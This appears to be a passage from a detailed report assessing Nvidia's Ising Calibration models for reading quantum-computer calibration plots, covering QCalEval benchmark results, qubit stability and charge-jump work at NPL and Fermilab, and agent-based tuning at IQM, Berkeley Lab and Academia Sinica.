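In announcing version 1.5, Nvidia said the model was 86.68% better than version 1 when given examples. The published averages, 81.2 for version 1.5 and 44.5 for version 1, give a gain of about 83%. Nvidia doesn't explain the difference, but a different choice of judge for the free-text question could account for it. On the benchmark's GitHub page, Nvidia attributes the scores to GPT-5.4 alone, but the paper describes them as an average of two judges.

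The gain is real, but all of it could have come from the change of base model. The model card for version 1.5 shows that the new base, Gemma 4 31B, also averages 81.2 with examples before any training by Nvidia, so a laboratory would have seen the same improvement by replacing version 1 with plain Gemma.

| Model | Zero-shot, all six questions | Zero-shot, diagnosis | With examples, three questions | With examples, diagnosis |
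|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising Calibration 1 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 44.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (base of version 1) | 55.5 | 50.6 | 43.9 | 33.9 |
| Ising Calibration 1.5 | 74.5 | 76.5 | 81.2 | 86.9 |
| Ising Calibration 1.5, compressed | 71.0 | 71.6 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B (base of version 1.5) | 68.8 | 62.1 | 81.2 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 71.2 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.8 | 60.5 | 85.1 | 89.4 |
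| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 | 61.3 | 78.4 | 81.4 |

Version 1.5 and Gemma have equal averages because two changes cancel out. With examples, Nvidia's training raised the score for extracting parameters from 76.9 to 85.0 but lowered the score for explaining the result from 80.6 to 71.7. Diagnosis hardly changed, with 205 correct plots instead of 203. This tradeoff is reasonable for an agent that needs numbers and status codes, but a researcher who wants an explanation of a strange plot may prefer plain Gemma.

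Nvidia's training helps more when the model is given no examples. It raised Gemma's zero-shot diagnosis score from 62.1 to 76.5, a gain of 35 correct plots, or about three and a half standard errors. Version 1.5 is therefore about as good as version 1 on a single plot, and it also keeps Gemma's ability to learn from examples. It is the better choice for most laboratories, even though the headline percentage is a poor measure of Nvidia's own contribution.

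According to its model card, Nvidia's *Ising Calibration 1.5 31B NVFP4* (2026), the compressed version averages 71.0 without examples, so it keeps only 2.2 of the 5.7 points that Nvidia's training added to Gemma. Its score on the outcome question drops from 66.3 to 57.6, and it diagnoses 12 fewer plots correctly. Nvidia's description of "only a small cost in accuracy" fits the results with examples much better, since the average there falls by less than a point. A laboratory that runs the compressed version on a desktop computer should therefore supply example plots if it can.

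### Newer closed models

Version 1.5 is competitive, as Nvidia claims, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were the leading closed models when Cao and colleagues tested them in April. With examples, it beats GPT-5.4, and on diagnosis it is only seven plots behind Gemini, or about one standard error. Nvidia's claim that version 1.5 outperforms all open models is overstated. Without examples, it averages 0.2 points less than version 1, which is also open, and with examples it only ties with Gemma.

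In July, Nvidia also called the model comparable with two newer closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, but the text of its announcement contains no scores for either. Several generations of closed models have come out since April. The best available comparison between them uses a different test, Chartography, which the data-labelling company Surge AI runs on specialised charts such as contour maps, candlestick charts and Bode plots. GPT 5.6 Sol scores 45% on it, while Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6%, GPT 6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%.

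Chartography doesn't test either version of Ising or cover quantum hardware, so its scores can't be converted into QCalEval points. But the closed model that Nvidia compared with version 1.5 in July is now far behind the leaders at reading difficult charts. Newer models may well have overtaken version 1.5 on calibration plots too, especially with examples in the prompt. In that case, the main remaining reason to choose version 1.5 would be that a laboratory can run it on its own computers.

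### What a laboratory should test first

QCalEval can help a laboratory choose which models to try, but its 57 hardware plots from other people's machines can't predict how well a model will read the laboratory's own plots. To measure that, the laboratory needs a test set of its own plots with known outcomes. Most laboratories can build one from their archives, since a failed calibration usually becomes obvious later. The set should include many failures that look like successes, such as sweeps that are slightly too short, beating, and poor fits to clean data.

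The results should list false successes separately from false alarms, because a false success can put a wrong setting into the machine, while a false alarm wastes one repeat of the experiment. The number of plots also matters. Even if the model passes none of 100 failed experiments as a success, the true false-success rate could be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. If a tenth of the 2,400 experiments in one pass over a 100-qubit chip fail at first, a 3% rate would mean about seven undetected failures per pass.

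The laboratory should also test the model with the same background text, number of example plots and compressed or uncompressed version that the agent will use. The test should include some failures that don't match any example in the prompt. For version 1.5, Nvidia suggests a temperature of 0.2, a setting that adds a little randomness to the output, so the laboratory should run each plot several times to see whether the diagnosis changes.

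Finally, the laboratory should run the same plots through plain Gemma 4, the numerical checks it already has, and, if its data policy allows, a current closed model. If a threshold on the fit's uncertainty catches the same failures, the laboratory doesn't need a vision-language model for that experiment.

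## Checking whether a qubit is stable: the National Physical Laboratory and Fermilab

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and Fermilab use Ising Calibration to check whether a superconducting qubit has stayed the same over minutes or hours, which is a narrower job than tuning a whole processor. NPL has the model examine records of T1, while Fermilab and Northwestern University use it to look for sudden changes in the electric charge around a qubit. The two problems are physically linked because radiation that changes the charge can also shorten T1.

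### Why T1 does not stay constant

To measure T1, a laboratory puts the qubit into its excited state, waits for a time t and reads it out. The probability that the qubit is still excited is

P(t) = exp(−t/T1)

If T1 is 100 microseconds, the qubit is still excited in 61% of cases after 50 microseconds, in 37% after 100 and in 14% after 200. As with a Rabi plot, the laboratory repeats the cycle many times, here at several delays, and fits the curve to the share of 1s at each delay. This gives one value of T1, which may be different an hour later.

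A qubit decays by losing energy to its surroundings, including two-level defects, which are tiny flaws in the chip's materials that can switch between two states. A defect absorbs energy best when its frequency is close to the qubit's, so T1 drops when a defect's frequency drifts close and recovers when it moves away. Radiation can cause these shifts. Gaytan-Villarreal, Meiring and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Detection of Charge Jumps in Superconducting Qubits*, explain that charge trapped in the chip can shift the frequencies of defects even beside a qubit designed to be insensitive to charge.

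These changes affect computations directly. During a 10-microsecond wait, an excited qubit with a T1 of 100 microseconds decays about 10% of the time. If T1 falls to 60 microseconds, it decays about 15% of the time.

### Stable, jumping or drifting

In April, NPL announced that Ising Calibration could determine whether a qubit's coherence time was stable, fluctuating suddenly or drifting gradually. The useful plot for this check shows repeated T1 measurements over time.

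Take an invented qubit with a T1 of about 100 microseconds. To save time, the laboratory uses a single delay of 100 microseconds, measures 1,000 times and calculates T1 = −t/ln P. The share of 1s is about 0.37, with a standard error of √(0.37 × 0.63/1,000), or 0.015. That translates into an error of about 4 microseconds in T1. Here are three records the laboratory might get from one reading per hour, in microseconds:

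| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 103 | 96 | 101 | 105 | 94 | 99 | 102 | 97 | 99.6 |
| Jumping | 102 | 97 | 61 | 58 | 62 | 100 | 104 | 60 | 80.5 |
| Drifting | 100 | 95 | 91 | 82 | 79 | 71 | 66 | 60 | 80.5 |

The first record varies by about as much as measurement error alone would produce, so there is no evidence that the qubit changed. The other two have the same mean, start near 100 microseconds and end at 60, but their values come in a different order. The jumping qubit moves between two levels in steps of 36 to 44 microseconds, as it would if a defect repeatedly moved close to the qubit's frequency and away again. The drifting qubit never changes by more than 9 microseconds in an hour.

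The right response depends on the type of instability. A laboratory might move a jumping qubit to another frequency, away from the suspected defect, or discard data from the bad periods. It might look for a slow cause of a qubit's drift, such as temperature, and check the qubit more often. NPL mentions corrective actions only in general terms.

A qubit can also be unstable without the record showing it. If the jumping qubit switched between its two levels every few milliseconds, each reading would average over both, and the record would show a steady T1 of about 78 microseconds. "Stable" would correctly describe the plot even though the qubit was unstable.

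A few lines of code could sort these three records by their overall spread and largest step. A vision-language model is more useful when a record has gaps, failed fits or both drift and jumps, but such records are also harder to classify with a single label.

### The laboratory's own statistical method

NPL already had a more detailed way to study unstable qubits. Agarwal, Lindoy and colleagues (2025) tested it on three qubits of a five-qubit IBM processor in *Fast-tracking and disentangling of qubit noise fluctuations*. Abhishek Agarwal and his co-author Ivan Rungger later helped write QCalEval.

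Each run consisted of 99 short experiments that covered 33 waiting times, from zero to 68 microseconds, and three kinds of readout. The team repeated the run two million times, or about 200 million experiments in total. They averaged each run with only its nearest neighbours in time, instead of averaging over a long period. For each moment, they then fitted the qubit's frequency, its decay rate (1/T1) and the rate at which a superposition loses its phase.

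The second part of the method separates overlapping fluctuations. It assumes that the qubit's frequency switches between two values. The software goes through the record point by point and starts a new segment when a point doesn't fit those two values. After describing the fastest jumps, it removes them and searches what remains for slower ones. Agarwal and colleagues could follow frequency jumps of about 20 kilohertz with a time resolution of 30 to 60 milliseconds over several hours. They traced the fastest jumps to single electrons tunnelling on and off the qubit, and slower ones to defects and to changes in the surrounding charge.

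T1 was much harder to follow at that speed. It seemed to vary within a second, but the measurement uncertainty was about as large as the variation, and a simulated qubit with a constant T1 showed similar apparent variation. Over 10 to 1,000 seconds, T1 did fluctuate, roughly as "1/f noise", in which slow variations are stronger than fast ones. Longer records therefore tend to show larger changes, which complicates a three-way classification because a qubit that looks stable for ten minutes may appear to drift over a day.

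The statistical method gives the size and rate of the fluctuations with their uncertainties, which physicists need to identify a cause. Ising Calibration gives a category and an explanation, and it works from an ordinary plot without 200 million special measurements. Its output may be enough to pick out the few qubits on a large chip that need attention. NPL's announcement included no comparison of the two approaches and no accuracy figure for the model.

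### Charge jumps 107 metres underground

Fermilab's work with the model grew out of an experiment on radiation. The Northwestern Experimental Underground Site (NEXUS) is in a former particle-physics tunnel at Fermilab, 107 metres below the surface, where the rock stops more than 99% of cosmic-ray muons. Fermilab's *Scientists head underground to measure effects of gamma rays on superconducting qubits* gives two reasons for the research: physicists hope to use qubits as dark matter detectors, and builders of quantum computers want to know which errors radiation causes.

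When a gamma ray hits the chip, it knocks electrons loose in the silicon. Flaws in the material trap some of the freed charge, and its electric field suddenly changes the charge that nearby qubits sense. This change is called a charge jump. It usually lasts, because trapped charge rarely escapes by itself at temperatures near absolute zero. Most modern superconducting qubits are built to be insensitive to charge, but the team at NEXUS used a chip with four mildly sensitive qubits that could serve as charge sensors.

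The measurement is a Ramsey experiment with a fixed waiting time, repeated while the electronics sweep a voltage that adds charge to the qubit. The share of 1s rises and falls along the sweep, and the pattern repeats each time the added charge grows by one electron's charge. In a colour plot of many sweeps, the peaks line up as stripes. A charge jump suddenly shifts the stripes, by a quarter of their spacing if the jump is a quarter of an electron's charge. A jump of exactly one electron's charge would leave no visible shift, and a jump of 0.8 of an electron's charge looks like a jump of 0.2 in the opposite direction.

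Bratrud, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of correlated charge noise in superconducting qubits at an underground facility*, compared jump rates with a lead shield around the refrigerator open and closed. They counted jumps of at least a tenth of an electron's charge. The rates are in millihertz (mHz), or events per thousand seconds:

| Measurement | Shield open | Shield closed |
|---|---|---|
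| Measuring time | 23.9 hours | 22.1 hours |
| Relative gamma radiation | 20 | 1 |
| Jumps per qubit | 0.51 mHz (one every 33 minutes) | 0.19 mHz (one every 88 minutes) |
| Joint jumps, qubits 0.34 mm apart | 0.29 mHz | 0.04 mHz |
| Joint jumps, qubits 0.64 mm apart | 0.27 mHz | 0.10 mHz |
| Joint jumps, qubits over 3 mm apart | 0.03 to 0.08 mHz | None |

Joint jumps matter because error correction works best when errors in different qubits are independent. About half the jumps in a qubit coincided with a jump in its close neighbour when the shield was open. With the shield closed, qubits more than 3 millimetres apart had no joint jumps in 22 hours.

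The shield cut the gamma radiation by a factor of 20 but the jump rate by only a factor of 2.7, so something else was causing most of the remaining jumps. Lead author Grace Bratrud and colleagues suggest several explanations, including slowly released charge in the chip and a source of radiation inside the refrigerator. In Fermilab's article, Bratrud called the cause "still up for debate".

The team found the jumps using software that compared each sweep with a template made from about 20 clean ones and recorded a jump when the fit suddenly got worse. On simulated data, the software caught more than 70% of the jumps in every qubit. It did not use a vision-language model, and the preprint, *First Measurement of Correlated Charge Noise in Superconducting Qubits* (2024), came out almost two years before Ising.

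### Six tasks and some artificial clean scans

According to Northwestern, the NEXUS data came from a month-long measurement campaign. The journal paper covers about 46 hours of it. The university's researchers have made the charge-jump data available worldwide through the American Science Cloud, a shared platform for research data. They also turned some of the scans into a test for Ising Calibration. Sara Sussman, a Fermilab physicist who co-wrote both the NEXUS paper and *QCalEval*, wrote Northwestern's account of the work.

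The model has six tasks for each image, based on QCalEval's six questions. As in QCalEval, it first describes the figure, classifies the outcome, explains the pattern and assesses the quality of the result. The last two tasks are specific to charge jumps. The model counts and locates the jumps, then answers yes or no when asked whether the qubit's environment was stable during the scan. For an image with two breaks, it should report two jumps and their positions, then answer "no".

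The number of jumps is the most valuable answer for a physicist, but it is useful only if the model's rate of missed jumps is known. Bratrud and colleagues divided the number of jumps they found by the share their software could detect. If Ising Calibration missed three jumps in ten, a laboratory could correct its count in the same way, provided that someone had measured the share the model detects for jumps of different sizes. Northwestern says the team validated the model's ability to identify jumps, separate clean scans from disturbed ones and flag anomalies, but it gives no scores.

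Clean scans were rare in the real data, so the researchers added artificial ones. The more time an image covers, the less likely it is to be clean. If jumps arrive at random at the shield-open rate, the chance of seeing none in T seconds is exp(−0.00051 × T), which is 16% for one hour and 0.4% for three. The artificial scans ensure that false alarms lower a model's score on the last task. Without them, almost no images would be clean, and a model could answer "not stable" every time and still get a nearly perfect score.

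If most clean scans are artificial and most disturbed ones are real, a model might tell them apart by the texture of the noise instead of by the jumps. Ruling this out would require a test that includes artificial scans with jumps and real scans without them. Northwestern says the artificial scans cover a wider range of conditions than clean scans alone, so the test may already include some of these.

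### Running the model at Fermilab

Northwestern reports that Fermilab has installed Ising on its central GPU cluster and registered it with the laboratory's model router, a service that receives requests at a single network address and passes each one to the right model. A researcher can send a plot to this address from an analysis program and get the model's answer back without having to find a GPU or maintain the software. Northwestern's researchers have access through their partnership with Fermilab. The laboratory uses the same setup for NVQCA, a calibration agent based on Ising Calibration.

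The router should also make it easy to compare Ising with other models the laboratory hosts. Northwestern does not say how often researchers use Ising. Future tests will use data from NEXUS and two other Fermilab facilities for quantum sensors, QUIET and LOUD.

### What nine and twelve plots can show

QCalEval includes both kinds of plot, with 9 samples of T1 fluctuations and 12 of Ramsey charge tomography, its name for the striped scans. In the breakdown by Cao and colleagues, which leaves out Ising Calibration, the numbers of correct diagnoses without example plots were as follows, with ordinary T1 decay curves added for comparison:

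| Model | T1 fluctuations (of 9) | Ramsey charge tomography (of 12) | Single T1 decay (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 (100%) | 9 (75%) | 9 (75%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 (100%) | 9 (75%) | 6 (50%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7 (78%) | 9 (75%) | 6 (50%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 8 (89%) | 8 (67%) | 6 (50%) |

One plot changes a score by 11 percentage points in the first column and 8 in the others, so the table is too imprecise to rank the models. A perfect 9 out of 9 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 72%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. For 9 out of 12, the 95% range is about 43% to 95%. Cao and colleagues also warn against drawing fine-grained conclusions about single types of experiment.

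In the first column, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the base of version 1, diagnosed eight of the nine T1 records correctly before Nvidia trained it, so the training could have added at most one correct answer on these plots. Several general models could probably do NPL's check, which makes its success with Ising believable but not strong evidence for using a specialised model. Charge jumps leave more room for improvement, although the base model already got two thirds of those scans right.

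Three of the four models did worse on the single decay curves, and every point in a T1 record comes from one such curve. In one of the test's failure cases, the delays end too early. If T1 is 100 microseconds and the longest delay is 20, the signal falls only to 82%, and the fitted T1 may be far off. Every general model that Cao and colleagues tested scored below 10% on QCalEval's question about the outcome in this case. A few such fits could make a steady qubit's T1 appear to jump, so a laboratory should check the individual decays before it asks a model about the whole record.

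### No reported use on a running device

Neither laboratory has reported Ising Calibration acting on a running quantum device. NPL says it is integrating the model into its measurement systems and has shown that the model can assess T1 automatically. In the next phase, it plans to work on AI-driven calibration at scale and on "assurance frameworks" for checking whether AI tools' outputs can be trusted. Those frameworks will require accuracy figures, which the April announcement did not include.

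The reported work at Fermilab uses recorded data. Bratrud told Northwestern that the model "could even enable real-time jump identification". Researchers could then watch for charge jumps in one qubit while monitoring a different kind of noise in another. A model that takes several seconds per image could easily keep up, since a qubit at NEXUS had a jump about every half hour.

Gaytan-Villarreal, Bratrud and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon, Fermilab and Northwestern have trained a separate neural network to react faster. It has 1,649 parameters; version 1 of Ising Calibration has about 21 million times as many. The network runs on the electronics that control the qubits and takes 32 microseconds per decision. If it detects a jump, the controller could pause the experiment and start a recalibration.

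The researchers trained the network on 100,000 simulated scans based on NEXUS measurements. In a simulated test, it found 84% of the jumps, while the established template method found 87% with a similar rate of false alarms. The template method has to be tuned separately for each qubit, but one network worked for all of them. Gaytan-Villarreal and colleagues have not yet tested the network on operating qubits, so real-time detection is still only planned for this tool too.

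The small network can only detect whether a scan contains a jump. Ising Calibration can describe an unfamiliar pattern and suggest possible causes, so the network could check every scan and Ising Calibration could analyze the unusual ones.

### Fermilab's later projects with Nvidia

Fermilab has since worked with Nvidia on two other projects, and Ising does not appear to be part of either. In September 2026, Nvidia released CUDA-Q Logical, software for planning applications on future error-corrected quantum computers. *Nvidia's new quantum layer cut Fermilab's design work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Fermilab team used it to explore combinations of algorithms, error-correction codes and hardware. Anna Grassellino, the laboratory's chief technology officer, said this took three weeks instead of the usual five months or so. The results are estimates for machines that don't exist yet, so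 there were no calibration plots for Ising to read.

The second project is a platform for designing quantum and conventional computers together, which Nvidia, IBM and Fermilab announced on 16 November at a supercomputing conference in Chicago. *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes* (Rojas, 2026) describes it as a plan to place Nvidia's GPU systems next to IBM's quantum computers. IBM (2026) says the partners want to learn how the two technologies can grow together in modular machines. Nvidia's summary lists its DGX B200 computers and IBM's Nighthawk processor as parts of the wider collaboration, but does not list Ising. The decoding algorithm that Nvidia announced the same day is a separate development.

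## Tuning superconducting processors: IQM, Berkeley Lab and Academia Sinica

IQM, Berkeley Lab's Advanced Quantum Testbed and Academia Sinica want AI agents to tune superconducting processors with little or no human help, whereas NPL and Fermilab use Ising Calibration to judge whether a qubit has changed. IQM has announced a design that checks many qubits at once. Academia Sinica says it can calibrate the readout of a five-qubit chip with a single command. Berkeley Lab has made a video of a calibration agent without naming the model it uses. None of the three has published a calibration time or an error rate for this work.

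### The order of the steps

The order in which a laboratory tunes a superconducting qubit's settings matters, because most measurements rely on the results of earlier ones. *Physical qubit calibration on a directed acyclic graph* (Kelly, O'Malley and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google's team uses simple measurements to supply the settings for more demanding ones, with software that tracks the dependencies between them.

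The process starts with readout. Each qubit sits next to a resonator, a circuit whose frequency shifts slightly with the qubit's state. Researchers send microwaves to the resonator, sweep their frequency and look for a dip in the returning signal. *Case Study* (Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how MIT researchers had an OpenAI model do this on a new six-qubit chip. The six dips lay between about 7.29 and 7.75 gigahertz. For the first qubit, the dip moved by only 0.17 megahertz when the qubit changed from 0 to 1. The model also had to choose the power of the readout pulse, because too strong a pulse excites the qubit.

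To find the qubit's own frequency, the laboratory sends a pulse to the qubit just before reading the resonator. At the right frequency, the pulse excites the qubit, which changes the resonator's response. The first qubit on MIT's chip responded at 3.803 gigahertz. A pulse ten times stronger also produced a response at 3.727 gigahertz, which belongs to a third energy level that the computation doesn't use. An agent that confuses the two will start the next step with the wrong frequency.

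A Rabi scan then gives the strength of the pulse that flips the qubit, and DRAG calibration adjusts the pulse's shape. To refine the readout, the laboratory prepares the qubit many times in both 0 and 1 and plots each result as a point. The readout works well when the points form two separate clusters. Operations on pairs of neighbouring qubits come last. A common one is the CZ gate, which changes the pair's joint state only when both qubits are in 1.

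| Step | What the laboratory sets | What it needs first | Plots diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonator | Frequency and power of the readout pulse | Nothing | 15 of 15 |
| Qubit frequency | Frequency of the control pulse | A rough readout | 20 of 27 |
| Pulse strength (Rabi) | Strength that flips the qubit | Qubit frequency | 24 of 32 |
| Pulse shape (DRAG) | Correction that keeps the qubit in 0 and 1 | Frequency and strength | 10 of 15 |
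| Readout | Strength and length of the readout pulse | A pulse that reliably prepares 1 | 8 of 15 |
| Two-qubit gates | Coupling, timing and phase | All of the above for both qubits | 4 of 4 (coupler frequency only) |

The last column shows how Gemini 3.1 Pro did on the matching QCalEval plots when given no examples, according to Cao and colleagues. Plots from the later single-qubit steps were harder to read. The Qwen model that Nvidia used as the base for version 1 of Ising Calibration scored 15 of 15 on resonators but 3 of 15 on both pulse shape and readout.

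QCalEval has a gap in its coverage of superconducting two-qubit gates. Its four coupler plots show only the coupler's frequency, and its only CZ plots come from neutral atoms. Version 1's training covered the same types of experiment, so a laboratory that wants help with superconducting CZ gates would probably need to train the model further or give it a good description of the experiment.

Real calibration sequences are more complicated than the table shows. Finding the qubit's frequency requires a readout, but refining the readout requires a working control pulse. Kelly and colleagues resolve such circular dependencies by calibrating both settings roughly, then repeating the process more precisely. Chips with adjustable frequencies need extra steps. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) describes a stage for allocating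 frequencies to the qubits before fine calibration.

### How an early mistake spreads

Suppose an agent stores a frequency for an invented qubit that is 5 megahertz off. It then runs a Rabi scan with pulses that last 40 nanoseconds. For a pulse of constant strength, the probability of flipping the qubit is

P = f²/(f² + d²) × sin²(πt√(f² + d²))

Here t is the length of the pulse, d is the frequency error, and f is the pulse's strength, given as the rate at which the qubit would cycle between 0 and 1 if the frequency were right. P first reaches 100% at f = 12.5 megahertz when d is 0, but its first peak is only 85% when d is 5 megahertz.

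The Rabi plot still shows a clean oscillation, but its peak is low. This is easy to miss before the readout is calibrated, because the vertical axis may show a raw voltage instead of a probability. The agent stores the pulse strength at that peak. When it later prepares the qubit in 1 to test the readout, about 15% of the results land in the cluster for 0. The readout may be fine even though this looks like a readout problem. If the agent changes the readout pulse, it may spoil a good setting and leave the wrong frequency uncorrected.

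The QCalEval readout experiment in which the pulse failed to excite the qubit is a more extreme case. The results split 80/20 between the two clusters when the qubit should have been in 0, and 76/24 when it should have been in 1. GPT-5.4 identified two clusters and classified the experiment as a success. Catching the problem required comparing the shares in the two panels and concluding that an earlier step had failed.

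Google's system, Optimus, works out how far back to go by measuring only a few points and comparing them with the expected curve. If they match, it keeps the setting. If the curve has shifted, it recalibrates that setting. If the points look like noise, it treats an earlier setting as wrong and checks the steps that this one directly depends on, going further back only if those also return noise. A vision-language model could sort a plot into the same three cases, but the surrounding software would still need the map of dependencies to act on the result.

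Optimus also gives each calibration an expiry time, because a setting that drifts partway through the sequence can "poison the data" of later steps. In *Quantitative Rules for Parallel Calibration and Drift-Resilient Maintenance*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed 26 qubits and 36 couplers on a 66-qubit processor for about two days and calculated how much of the permitted gate error a typical hour of drift in each setting would use up. Drift in the coupling for CZ gates would use about 7%, drift in qubit frequency about 4%, and drift in the strength of the control pulse only 0.03%. An agent tuning a similar chip should therefore recheck frequencies and couplings often, but can leave the pulse strength alone for much longer.

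### IQM's parallel inspection

In April, IQM announced "visual agents" to handle the many plots that calibration produces. At each stage, the agents inspect the results of many qubits simultaneously. They work inside IQM's existing calibration system and supplement it. This suggests that the existing software measures the qubits, the agents read all the plots from that stage, and the system then repeats failed measurements or moves on, though IQM does not describe the process in that much detail.

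The announcement refers only to Ising models "fine-tuned for quantum tasks". Quantum Computing Report (2026) identifies them as Ising Calibration, which fits their use for reading plots. It is unclear whether IQM trained the model further on plots from its own machines or was describing Nvidia's earlier training.

IQM justifies the design by noting that the number of interaction channels between qubits grows faster than the number of qubits. How much faster depends on what counts as a channel. If only direct neighbours count, going from a four-by-five grid of 20 qubits to a ten-by-ten grid of 100 raises the number of pairs from 31 to 180, about a sixfold increase for five times as many qubits. If any two qubits on the chip can disturb each other, the number of pairs rises from 190 to 4,950. Tuning two-qubit gates mostly involves direct neighbours, while unwanted interactions can reach further.

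### What parallel inspection saves on a 20-qubit chip

The benefit of reading plots in parallel depends on how the laboratory takes the measurements. Take an invented chip with 20 qubits in a four-by-five grid and assume the following:

- The chip needs five single-qubit steps, with one plot per qubit at each step.
- A measurement takes two minutes, whether it covers one qubit or all 20.
- The model takes 10 seconds to read a plot, and the GPU can handle 20 plots at once without slowing down.
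- Every measurement succeeds the first time.

If the laboratory measures all the qubits together but inspects the plots in turn, each step takes 120 seconds of measurement and 200 seconds of reading. Inspecting the plots together cuts the reading to 10 seconds. The totals for all five steps are:

| Measurement | Plots inspected in turn | Plots inspected together | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One qubit at a time | 217 minutes | 201 minutes | 7% |
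| All qubits together | 27 minutes | 11 minutes | 59% |

Inspecting plots in parallel saves a lot of time only when the measurements also run in parallel. Otherwise, the chip is the bottleneck, and the software could inspect one qubit's plot while measuring the next qubit. Yankelevich and colleagues concluded that adding more agents would not speed up the work they did with their own agent, because the measurements ran one after another and could take several minutes each.

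IQM's case is stronger if its system measures many qubits at once, which Wu and colleagues show can work. They drove all 66 qubits on their chip simultaneously and still measured single-qubit errors below 0.4%. But the speedup for single-qubit experiments levelled off at about 29 times, because the electronics still had to prepare pulses, transfer data and update settings for each qubit. The assumption that 20 qubits take no longer than one is therefore somewhat optimistic.

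Two-qubit gates allow much less parallel calibration. When Wu and colleagues calibrated a CZ gate alone, imperfect control caused an average error of 0.54%. The error was 0.61% when the active couplers were at least four steps apart on the chip and 0.91% when they were two steps apart. A laboratory therefore has to divide the qubit pairs into groups and calibrate one group at a time.

If the invented chip's 31 pairs must be measured in 12 groups, with 10 minutes per group and one plot per pair, they add 125 minutes when the plots are inspected in turn and 122 minutes when they are inspected in parallel. The full calibration then takes 152 minutes with inspection in turn and 133 minutes with parallel inspection, a saving of only about an eighth. The saving would be larger compared with a person reading the plots, because people take breaks and go home at night, but any automated inspection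 would have that advantage.

Failures complicate parallel inspection. If each measurement has a 10% chance of failing, all 20 qubits pass a given step only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The system must either hold the successful qubits back or advance them while it repeats the others. Inspecting a whole stage together can also help diagnose faults. On the 66-qubit chip, for example, an average of six qubits share each readout line, so if all the qubits on one line lose their signal at once, the line is a more likely cause than six separate faults. An agent that sees only one qubit's plot can't detect this, so some part of the system has to compare the agents' answers.

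### What IQM has not published

IQM says its system enables high uptime and consistent performance without quantum specialists on site. This matters to its customers, which include supercomputing centres that may struggle to hire such specialists. But the announcement doesn't give calibration times, gate fidelities, uptime figures or how often a person has to step in. It also doesn't name the processor or say how many qubits the agents handled.

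IQM has suitable machines. *Technology and Performance Benchmarks of IQM's 20-Qubit Quantum Computer* (2024) describes the company's technology and says that IQM uses the same solutions in systems with up to 150 qubits. Cao and colleagues cite that paper when they credit partners for QCalEval's data. Its benchmarks predate Ising by almost two years, so they can't show what the agents contribute, but they could serve as a baseline.

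The fairest comparison would be with IQM's own calibration software before it added the agents. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which conventional automatic recalibration kept a 20-qubit machine running unattended for more than 100 days. If IQM's existing software already handles routine recalibration, the agents will be most useful for unusual failures that would otherwise require a specialist. IQM does not appear to have published any results since April showing how well the agents handle such failures.

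### Berkeley Lab's open control system

The Advanced Quantum Testbed has documented its hardware much better than its use of Ising. The testbed uses QubiC (Quantum bit Controller), which sends control pulses to qubits and processes the returning signals. QubiC runs on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, which makes it fast enough to react during an experiment. Its design is open source, and a laboratory can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. Users from national laboratories, universities and industry have worked with it at the testbed.

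Berkeley Lab announced on 28 October 2025 that it would connect QubiC to Nvidia's hardware through NVQLink. *Platform Architecture for Tight Coupling of High-Performance Computing with Quantum Processors* (2025) describes a "real-time host", a computer that NVQLink connects to the control system and that responds while the quantum program runs. The testbed uses a DGX Spark as this host.

In March 2026, Berkeley Lab reported that the connection worked and that it expected to finish testing the hardware that month. A 100-gigabit link carries measurement data directly into the GPU's memory, largely bypassing the host's main processor. The GPU can then analyse the data and send new instructions back to QubiC. Gang Huang, who leads the QubiC project, said standard networking technology would let one GPU system coordinate several control boards.

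Reading plots does not need such a fast link. The link is more useful for error correction and for deciding from a raw signal whether a qubit is in state 0 or 1. The March article lists both uses, along with gate tuning, among the team's plans for neural networks on the DGX Spark. It does not mention Ising, which Nvidia released a month later.

### Did the demonstration use Ising?

Berkeley Lab later presented a video of QubiC, NVQLink and the DGX Spark working together. According to the undated accompanying text, the system uses "agentic AI for autonomous qubit calibration" and leaves more time for experiments. The text doesn't name an AI model or specify which calibration steps the agent performed, on how many qubits, or how well they worked.

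Several facts suggest that Ising Calibration was involved. Nvidia lists the testbed as a user, and three Berkeley Lab researchers who work on QubiC, Huang, Yilun Xu and Neel Vora, co-wrote *QCalEval*. The DGX Spark in the video can also run the model.

But the QubiC team had a calibration agent before Ising existed. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in QubiC*, a 2025 physics conference abstract by Xu, Vora and colleagues, describes an agent based on a large language model. The team had also put a neural network on QubiC's FPGA to identify the qubit's state, and retrained it during operation to compensate for drift. The agent in the video could be a newer version of the one in the abstract, with or without Ising. If it uses both, a general language model might choose the experiments while Ising interprets the plots.

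The video is therefore evidence that the testbed has a calibration agent, but not that the agent uses Ising Calibration. The evidence that the testbed uses Ising is Nvidia's list and the researchers' part in building the test. A note naming the model used to read the plots, or a public copy of the agent's code, would settle the question.

### Academia Sinica's chip programme

Academia Sinica has been more specific than Berkeley Lab about Ising. It announced on 17 April 2026 that it had integrated Ising into its quantum computing platform, where several AI agents share the work of the calibration cycle and can also detect the qubits' frequencies. When a researcher types one command in ordinary language, the system can generate a series of experiments and complete the readout calibration of a chip with five qubits and four couplers.

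Academia Sinica's claim is more concrete than IQM's or Berkeley Lab's because it specifies a task and the size of the chip. Readout is only one part of the tuning sequence, and the announcement does not report that the agents calibrated pulse shapes or two-qubit gates. Academia Sinica says the approach "significantly improves testing efficiency" but gives no times, readout errors, success rate for the command or comparison with a human operator.

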